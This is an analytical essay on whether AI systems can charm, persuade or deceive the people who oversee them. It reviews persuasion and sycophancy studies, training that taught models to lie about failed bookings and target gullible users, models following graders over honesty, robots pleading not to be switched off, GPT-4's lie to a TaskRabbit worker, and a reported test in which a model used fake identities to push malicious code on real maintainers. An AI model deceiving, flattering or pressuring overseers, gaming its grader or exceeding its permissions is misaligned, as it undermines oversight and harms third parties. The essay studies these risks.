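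Sabour and colleagues used imaginary choices to avoid harming anyone, and people may follow advice more readily when the product doesn't exist. Still, the experiment suggests that a model with an aim of its own doesn't need training in manipulation to pursue it, and that an overseer can't tell from the model's friendliness whether it has such an aim.

### Debaters, canvassers and a pound for charity

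The largest experiments on AI and influence measure persuasion, and they are also the best evidence against the idea that rapport is what makes AI systems influential. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tried to change people's views on British policy questions, as did several groups of humans, including debaters from world championships.

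The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on the platform and competed for bonuses of £1,000, but the models were still more persuasive. Compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political, the models moved people by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, six points more than the debaters did. Some of the debaters then received coaching, which included practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at key moments. They narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

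Humans drew level only when the researchers made the model write messages as short as a debater's and wait as long before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

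Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted model won because it made more factual claims per conversation, about 37 compared with the restricted model's 12. Across 13 groups of humans and models, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of view, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

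Warmth mattered much less. Slowing the model down lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their feeling of being understood by only 7. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations changed people's views no more than the others did.

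However, the researchers had instructed the models to rely on information, because earlier work had found that this persuades best. They didn't tell any model to rely on rapport, so the experiments didn't test how persuasive a warm but uninformative model would be. The link between claims and persuasion isn't settled either. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but their results for prompts that emphasise information contrasted with earlier findings that such prompts help.

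An agent that answers an overseer's doubt about its code with 20 technical reasons in one second may get its way because she can't check them all, even if she doesn't like the agent. If so, staying emotionally distant from it wouldn't protect her. The constrained condition suggests that shorter, slower messages would help somewhat, although the model in that condition was still about as persuasive as a coached champion.

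Opinions on policy also differ greatly from concessions, so the fourth experiment is more relevant. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the model increased it by about 21 pence.

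The model again relied on information, this time about what a donation achieves. But participants also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They rated it higher on everything the researchers asked about, perhaps only because people who had been convinced thought well of whoever convinced them. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of facts.

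It does show that a model can influence what people do as well as what they say they believe, if only just. The researchers had given people the money a few minutes earlier, the cause was a good one, and giving 50 pence didn't require breaking a rule.

### Do people hold back from a machine?

Gressel's agent passed for a human with the volunteers on WhatsApp, but an overseer knows that the agent they run is software. If people tell software less than they tell other people, that knowledge gives the overseer some protection that the volunteers lacked.

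People can disclose personal information even when they know they are talking to a machine. All 502 participants in Zhan and colleagues' study knew this, and more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot designed to collect personal details gave it some. They might have told a human more, or less. One participant objected that an AI had no need for the information, but others may speak more freely because no person is there to judge them.

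To separate these possibilities, an experiment would have to present the same conversation to some people under a human name and to others with an AI label. None of these disclosure studies did that. Comparing the studies with each other doesn't help, because the WhatsApp volunteers had a week of contact and were asked to install an app, while the chatbot users had a single session and were asked about themselves.

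There is more evidence on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect on people's views. In their own experiments, participants weren't told whether their partner was human. Slowing the model down made it seem more human but less persuasive, so seeming human can't have been its main advantage. These results are about opinions, though, and people who accept a machine's argument may still refuse to tell it a secret.

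Asking a chat partner whether it is an AI does not replace labeling it as one. In the WhatsApp study, some participants suspected during the week that a partner was an AI but accepted its excuses. Once participants learned that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 could tell which, but by then they had reason to look back for signs. The researchers also instructed three commercial models to play a human, then asked them 300 times whether they were AI and never got an honest answer.

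### The dispute over the real world

Models have beaten professional persuaders in experiments, but Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, argues that we mostly don't see the effects elsewhere. Linch accepts that models match or beat experts in short text conversations, but thinks that when persuasion includes deception and long relationships, their ability falls somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch also thinks the donation study's result is overstated, because people's willingness to give away part of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

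Part of the argument rests on how much different industries use language models. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, points out that industries built on persuasion seem to use them about as much as other office-based industries do, whereas software companies adopted them very quickly once they became good at programming. If models could sell better than salespeople, firms would have noticed and adopted them for sales just as quickly.

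Scammers, whose income depends on winning trust, are an exception. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said the work involved ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. But people still ran the conversations, partly because forced labour cost less than the software, and the most skilled workers took over when it was time to ask for money. This suggests that, at the time, scammers didn't trust a model with the most important step.

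AI persuasion may also reach few people and fade with time. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Getting voters to talk to a political chatbot is harder than persuading them once they do, which limits the threat for now. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that whatever led someone to a belief is likely to influence them again after a conversation with a model.

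The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues largely supports Stafford. They contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, people who had talked to the model months earlier gave no more of another pound they received than people who had not.

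Laboratory results may also understate what models can do, because university researchers have to follow ethical rules that a manipulator can ignore. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o argue with people on a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's minds. The model did better than 98% of the forum's users, whereas paid raters in an earlier OpenAI test had placed its arguments above about 78% of human ones. The two tests measured different things, so the difference can't be attributed to the setting alone. But on Reddit the model also invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, which few university experiments would allow.

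People who expect the gap to close point to how quickly models can become more persuasive. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, further training and better instructions increase persuasion the most, while model size and personal tailoring matter less. A developer could therefore make an existing model considerably more persuasive without building a bigger one, though the institute also found that the same methods make it less accurate. More people are also talking to chatbots, which makes reaching them less of an obstacle. Linch expects models to become more persuasive than the best humans, possibly soon, but now considers it somewhat less likely that this will happen before AI research is fully automated.

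Linch's case for a gap seems right for elections and advertising, but it is less reassuring about oversight, where most of the limits on a political chatbot are missing. An operator reads her agent's messages as part of her job, so the agent doesn't have to tempt her into a conversation. Her approval takes effect the day she gives it, so it matters little if the agent's influence fades later. And if she works alone with the agent, she may hear nobody argue against its request, whereas a voter also hears from the other side before polling day.

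The slow uptake of AI in sales and marketing is also weak evidence about whether agents could win concessions from their overseers. To replace a salesperson, a model must find customers, meet them and keep them for years. An agent at work already deals with the one person it would need to persuade, and it has a record of everything she has asked for and corrected.

### Overseers have reasons to say no

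None of these experiments tested trained overseers who knew they were dealing with an AI and had a duty to refuse some of its requests. For most of the participants, cooperating was sensible. Those who chatted about their hobbies had no secret to keep, the WhatsApp volunteers had signed up to get to know someone, and the people who gave up part of a pound had no reason not to.

A duty to refuse could make a large difference. An evaluator has instructions about what she may reveal, colleagues she can ask, something to lose if she gets it wrong and, usually, some idea that the model might behave badly. But almost all the nurses in Hofling's experiment obeyed despite having such a duty.

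Overseers also face pressures that these participants didn't. They want the project to succeed, they have many other requests to handle, and they may have worked with the agent for months. The longest experiment lasted a week, and it was the only one that involved a relationship of any kind. The charity and policy experiments paired strangers for 15 minutes or less, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

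One conversation in the study by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to an overseer's situation than the rest. A participant wanted help organising project files for a team at work. The chatbot sympathised about how awkward the company's internal system was, and the participant agreed. It then offered to solve the problem in exchange for the login details. The participant refused because company policy didn't allow it, and went back to doing the job by hand. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate a failed attempt, so it doesn't show how often such a rule holds. But the participant, who had found the chatbot's story plausible enough to keep talking, was able to refuse without seeing through it.

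## Why would a model try to please or win over the people who judge it?

The chatbot that asked for login details was following the researchers' instructions. A company wouldn't tell its billing agent to charm the woman who oversees it, so if the agent does so, the cause is probably its training or its goals.

Three causes are plausible. Training may have rewarded pleasing answers and left the agent with a habit of thanking and agreeing, whether or not it needs anything. The agent may be trying to finish a task, such as deploying a fix before the weekend, and friendliness may be the quickest way to get the operator to waive a required review. Or it may have aims of its own and want to keep the operator's goodwill so that she doesn't restrict or replace it. The operator would see much the same message in each case. The evidence for the habit is strong, but the evidence for the other two causes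 is much weaker, at least for influence through rapport.

### How training on ratings rewards charm

Many developers train chat models partly on people's judgements, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chat model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters slightly prefer a warm answer to an equally good cold one, the reward model learns to score warmth more highly, and the chat model learns to write more warmly.

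An invented example shows how much warmth can get in this way. Suppose that

rating = quality + 0.3 × warmth

where quality and warmth vary independently from answer to answer, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model writes 16 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating.

The variance of the ratings is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09, so their standard deviation is about 1.04. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.84 rating points here. Quality accounts for 92% of the variance (1 ÷ 1.09) and therefore 92% of the gain, so it rises by about 1.7 standard deviations. Warmth provides the remaining 0.15 points. Each standard deviation of warmth adds 0.3 points to a rating, so warmth rises by about 0.5 standard deviations.

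The chosen answer is therefore typically warmer than about 69% of the model's ordinary answers, even though nobody asked for warmth. The developer would have trouble noticing, because quality still rises by 1.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 if answers were chosen on quality alone. Choosing the best of 100 answers instead would raise warmth more, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Warmth also rises more when raters judge quality poorly. If quality had a weight of only 0.3, the same as warmth, each would rise by about 1.25 standard deviations. People who rate an agent's code without being able to follow it may be close to this case.

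In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved more generally that picking the best-rated answer makes a trait more common if answers with that trait are overrepresented among the top-rated ones. A similar condition holds when developers gradually adjust a model in training. They then tested public reward models on questions where a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it.

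On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Selecting the best-rated answer made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. Training on ratings can therefore teach a model either to agree with people or to correct them, depending on what the raters reward.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the same person writes a request and rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the request. They haven't tested this, but an operator who gives feedback on her own agent does both.

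### Do people prefer models that agree with them?

The weight of 0.3 is made up, but recent studies suggest that people give credit for agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. In the 2025 preprint of that paper, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, in both imagined situations and live conversations.

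People also tend to choose sycophantic models when they can compare them with others. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabeled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and pick one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model more often mentioned objective advice.

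The same team ran a three-week experiment in which people discussed personal matters with one model every other day. Feeling understood by the model was the only reaction that grew from session to session, and it grew faster with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one. The models kept no memory of earlier conversations, so an agent that remembers six weeks of shared work might produce a stronger effect. However, findings from conversations about relationships and personal habits may not apply to conversations about billing software.

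More flattery doesn't always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model: an ordinary one, an objective one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. About 400 people then each discussed policy or drafted emails with one version. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

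The ordinary version may already have been agreeable enough, since it sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. If so, people penalize disagreement more than they reward extra praise. That would still push a model to agree, but give a developer little reason to make an agreeable model more flattering.

Ratings from real use show a similar preference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users appeared to have acted on the model's words against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret.

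These data can't show how the same users would have rated a more independent answer, and people who rate answers may differ from those who don't. But if a developer trained a model on thumbs-up ratings given before any regret, the model would learn to give answers that users later regret.

### When user feedback taught manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what would happen if a developer trained a model on user feedback. They used a small, safety-trained model, Llama 3 8B, and had other language models play the users and supply the feedback. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad feedback when the model told them about it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned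 to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, the model acted as a therapist to simulated users tempted by harmful behaviour. Only some users rewarded it for encouraging them, and those users had background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. An evaluator who did not seem gullible or dependent would have seen the model behave well. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little change.

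When the researchers let the trained models write out private reasoning, some of it looked like deliberate strategy, but most of it justified the rewarded behaviour, as if the model had found good reasons for it. A model can therefore learn to influence particular people in harmful ways without showing much sign of a plan.

The main weakness of these experiments was that the researchers had built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought such feedback was realistic for at least a minority of people. Five months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

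OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT‑4o added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The company described a general shift in behaviour and did not mention the model singling out susceptible people.

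OpenAI's decision to release the model is closer to a concession than the model's flattery is. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the formal tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. The people who approved the release may not have been charmed by the model themselves, but they relied on the approval of users who may have been.

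### What happens when developers train for warmth

Warmth and quality conflict when the person asking is wrong, although the example of the 16 answers treats them as independent. Developers often train models directly to be friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of such training on five models. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their content, and trained each model on the rewritten replies.

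The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions about medicine, general facts, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap was 11.9 points when the user said they were sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question.

Several checks point to warmth as the cause. When three of the models were instead trained on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. An evaluator who used only those tests would have missed the change.

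Why this happens is unclear. The models may have learned it from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, or earlier training on ratings may have linked warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and instructing models to be warm produced smaller and less consistent losses. They also tested the models on factual questions rather than code. But if the result carries over to code, a warm agent is more likely to agree with an operator who says she thinks its fix is safe, even when she is wrong.

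### Models that side with their grader

Developers also train models with automated graders, such as tests run on the code a model writes. Flattery doesn't work on tests, but a model can still learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect, because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what the grader rewards from what the developer wants by giving models false beliefs.

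Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents which said that its grader rewarded one style of code and its users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy wrote in the style it thought the grader wanted, the model was following the grader and not the users. The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Models from later stages followed the grader more, though the increase was clearer on some tasks than others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

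Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
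|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A late-stage model that believed its grader valued honesty would look trustworthy, but if it believed the opposite, it would usually lie to its supervisor. Honest behaviour in a test may therefore reflect only the model's belief about what the test rewards.

These results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and OpenAI's users never used these versions of o3. No one tested whether the results hold with a human judge. A model that looks for what its judge rewards would have a reason to be warm towards an evaluator who likes warmth, but this is an inference.

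### Influence with a purpose

The broken promises are also evidence that a model will mislead an overseer to finish a task. The late-stage model broke its promise about as often before it read any of the invented documents as afterwards, so the documents didn't create the behaviour. A false assurance to a supervisor is close to a pretext, although it doesn't depend on rapport.

Sabour and colleagues studied assistants with hidden aims and found that they mostly chose pleasant tactics, which is evidence about friendly influence. An agent that needs an approval could plausibly combine friendliness with deception, but neither experiment gave a model the chance to befriend a real overseer and then use that goodwill to get a task done. The evidence that models deceive to complete a task is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they build rapport for the same purpose is indirect.

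The argument that a model would please its overseers to protect itself is mostly theoretical. A model is less likely to achieve its aims if someone retrains it to pursue different ones, so a model that understands its situation has a reason to keep its overseers satisfied. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Their method can't separate the two, because both do what they believe the grader rewards. The two would behave differently once overseers could no longer affect them, because a model protecting other aims would then have no reason to keep pleasing its overseers. It would be dangerous to wait until then to find out which kind a model is.

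### Is sycophancy only a shallow habit?

Some researchers doubt that an AI system's flattery has much in common with a person's. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that a human flatterer wants something, picks the moment and may steer the conversation towards an opening for praise. A language model mostly reacts to users by agreeing with views they have already stated, and it does this with everyone because training favoured agreement.

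Du and colleagues also note that the effect on the listener can be much the same. People respond well to praise from a computer even when they can tell it is insincere. The agent can therefore impair the operator's judgement without planning to.

A model's motive for pleasing its overseer affects which mistakes she makes. A habit of agreeing strengthens whatever she already thinks, so when she is inclined to reject a change, it would support the rejection. A model that needed her approval would push her to approve every time. The habit is therefore more dangerous with an overseer who already wants to approve, such as an evaluator whose employer is keen to release the model.

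A company could look for this difference in its logs. If the agent is as warm when it reports a finished task as when it asks for an exception, its warmth is more likely a habit. If it gets warmer just before making requests, the company has reason to suspect the warmth serves a purpose, though training on ratings could also have taught it to ask for things nicely.

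## Have machines already sought or won concessions from people?

Researchers had machines ask people for favours long before chatbots became common. In most of these experiments, a person wrote the request or steered the robot, so the results show how people respond to a machine, not what a machine would try by itself. More recently, outside any experiment on influence, a few AI models have asked real people for things.

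### Robots that objected to being switched off

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), about 50 people played a code-guessing game with the iCat, a small desktop robot with a cat's face. The robot gave either good or bad advice and was either polite or pushy. After the game, the experimenter told each person to switch the robot off by turning a dial, and said this would erase its memory and personality. As the person reached for the dial, the robot pleaded not to be switched off.

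People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off a polite robot that gave good advice, compared with 11.8 seconds for a pushy one that gave bad advice. Competence seems to have mattered most, particularly in a polite robot. Everyone eventually turned the dial to switch the robot off, so the polite, competent robot gained about 23 seconds over the pushy, incompetent one.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018), 85 participants did tasks with Nao, a knee-high humanoid robot that was either chatty or machine-like. The experimenter then left them alone with the robot and said they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them to leave it on.

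Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, while all 42 who didn't hear it switched the robot off. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though with so few people, the true rate of leaving the robot on after a plea could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. When asked why they left it on, some said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to go against its wishes, and some said the choice had been theirs.

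In the later experiment, people were no more likely to leave the chatty robot on than the machine-like one, and they hesitated longest when the machine-like robot suddenly pleaded. These results do not support the idea that friendliness makes people hesitate. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed. If so, surprise caused the hesitation, and one emotional message might affect an operator who has spent weeks with a businesslike agent more than a colleague whose agent is always effusive.

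Instructions may also make a difference. Everyone who was ordered to switch off the iCat did so, while 30% of those with a free choice left Nao on. The experiments differed in too many other ways to prove that the instructions were the cause. But leaving on a robot that nobody has told you to switch off is hardly a concession, so the Nao result is weak evidence about overseers who have a clear duty to stop a system.

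### Robots that asked to come in

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth and colleagues (2017) parked a wheeled robot outside a locked student residence at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in, against the building's rules. A researcher steered the robot remotely.

| Who the robot asked | Its appearance | Let it in |
|---|---|---|
| People on their own | Plain robot | 3 of 16 |
| Groups | Plain robot | 10 of 14 |
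| People on their own | Carrying food for an invented delivery company | 16 of 21 |

The delivery story raised the rate among people on their own from 19% to 76%, a difference that would arise by chance in about one in a thousand such experiments. The robot used a pretext that students see every day and had built no rapport with anyone. The higher rate among groups is harder to explain, since the nurses who could consult colleagues mostly refused an improper order. Perhaps people in a group feel safer around a strange robot, or a group needs only one member who thinks it would be fun to open the door.

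Fifteen of the individuals and groups told the researchers that the robot had made them think of a bomb, but 13 of them let it in anyway.

In 2019, researchers from Kaspersky and Ghent University ran a similar test with a robot at a building in Ghent that staff needed a badge to enter. About 40% of the people the robot asked held the door for it, and staff questioned it less when it carried a pizza box. In a separate part of the project, a small robot chatted with people and slipped in questions about details that websites often use to reset passwords, such as their date of birth and first car. All but one participant gave it such details. The work was a demonstration with few participants, but it produced the same general result in another country with a different robot.

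*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo et al., 2018) came closer to testing rapport. Sixty-one people played a treasure hunt with iCub, a robot the size of a small child. It chatted with them, asked personal questions and gave reliable hints about where to look. It then relied on the trust it had earned when it suggested that they gamble their winnings. Participants tended to warm to the robot, disclose sensitive information, follow its hints and take the gamble.

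The robot gave useful help first and made a risky suggestion later, which is the sequence that worries people about AI agents. But the study had no comparison group with a cold or unhelpful robot, so nobody can tell how many people would have answered the questions or gambled anyway. People in a game may also gamble because it is fun, particularly with money they had not expected to have.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

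OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the best-known case of a model lying to get a favour, which happened during a safety test. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was testing whether GPT-4 could gain resources on its own. It gave the model a task that required getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 concluded in its private reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

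This is a clear case of pretexting, and the worker granted the request. But the model had more help than many accounts suggest. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that a human tester had proposed using TaskRabbit and carried out the model's steps on the web, because GPT-4 couldn't browse. The model does seem to have come up with the lie on its own.

The worker wasn't overseeing GPT-4 and had little reason to refuse, since solving a puzzle for a customer with poor eyesight is reasonable. The two had exchanged only a few messages, so rapport played no visible part. The worker asked the right question but couldn't check the answer.

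### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, unlike the TaskRabbit worker, was an evaluator. In the autumn of 2021, as an engineer at Google, he began testing whether LaMDA, the company's chatbot model, produced discriminatory or hateful language. Over months of conversations, he came to believe that LaMDA was a person. In the spring of 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this, and they rejected it. He found a lawyer to represent the model and took his story to the Washington Post in June. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

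Lemoine gave LaMDA several things that Google's rules did not allow, though Google itself granted nothing. He published confidential conversations, arranged legal help and argued publicly that Google should ask for the model's consent before experimenting on it.

It is much less clear that LaMDA sought any of this. Lemoine said the model had asked for a lawyer, and in the transcript he published it expresses a fear of being turned off. But he had raised the subject of sentience himself, telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient and asking if that was true. A model trained to continue conversations agreeably would probably say yes. Lemoine, who is also a priest, said his view of LaMDA rested on his religious beliefs, so the model may have strengthened a conviction he was already inclined towards.

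The case shows that an evaluator whose job is to look for a model's faults can become attached to it, even when the model is much weaker than today's. It can't show how often this happens, because many other people at Google talked to LaMDA without reaching his conclusion.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, users' attachment to a model helped delay its removal. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had caused trouble that April, from ChatGPT's menu. Some users complained of lower usage limits and disrupted routines, while others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users would get GPT-4o back. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

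Users asked the company to keep GPT-4o, and it delayed the model's planned withdrawal by about six months. No evidence has shown that GPT-4o sought the delay or intended to protect itself. Training on users' approval probably helped make it likeable, and the people who liked it made the request. The company may also have been correcting a commercial mistake, since restoring a product that paying customers want is an ordinary decision.

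The case matters for oversight because the pressure on the company came from its customers. The people who decided to bring GPT-4o back may have felt no rapport with it. A company that wanted to withdraw a popular model because it was dangerous could face the same kind of protest, and giving in could do much more harm.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The most serious public case happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes a security exercise in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

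Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. However, most of the actions came from a single long effort.

In that run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then wrongly guessed that it could reach its target through a public software project. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. The model submitted malicious code to them and tried to persuade one of the maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts, to approve it.

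The Record, a security news site, reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked up the developers' public profiles. It then emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). An outside developer became suspicious, ran code from the model in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 responded by creating another false identity and using it to vouch for the change by email and in the public discussion.

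The model also argued with a maintainer, saying, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to have fixed them while trying to add the malicious code again (Kobayashi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*). It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

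The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the run ended only because the model had used up its allowance of text. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The XZ Utils attacker, known as Jia Tan, also appears to have invented supporters to press a lone maintainer. But Jia Tan had first spent months doing useful work, and Mythos 5 had no such work to offer. It asked for trust as a stranger, backed by other strangers, and relied far more on pretexting and pressure than on rapport.

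Unlike the TaskRabbit worker, the maintainers also had a way to check, because anyone with the skill could run the code and see what it did. AISI still describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of the cases, because it depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier.

None of the reported deception was aimed at the AISI staff running the test. The maintainer was an overseer only in a loose sense. He could approve or refuse the model's code but had no power over the model itself, and the model had hidden from him that it was an AI.

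### How much was the test to blame?

AISI accepts that the unusual conditions it had created partly enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately left internet access open. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the models not to deceive people, and nobody was watching the runs live. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped everything within about an hour.

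In some runs, a mistake in the instructions put the intended route to the solution off limits, so the model could hardly succeed without breaking a rule. Kobayashi reports that the model tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this mistake. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic cited the mistake as a reason to judge the model's overreach slightly less harshly than in an earlier incident.

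The mistake in the instructions can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the instructions were correct. An impossible task gives a model a reason to look for another way in, but it had other options, such as reporting that the task seemed impossible. AISI stresses that it never instructed the model to deceive anyone.

These conditions limit what can be inferred about ordinary use from the count of nine in 43. A company's billing agent normally runs with filters on and has a task it can finish. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But the filters were meant to detect hacking, so they might not flag an agent that invented a story to get a colleague's approval for a harmless-looking change.

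### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, it was playing along with the exercise and was mistaken about where the exercise ended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was at first unsure to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

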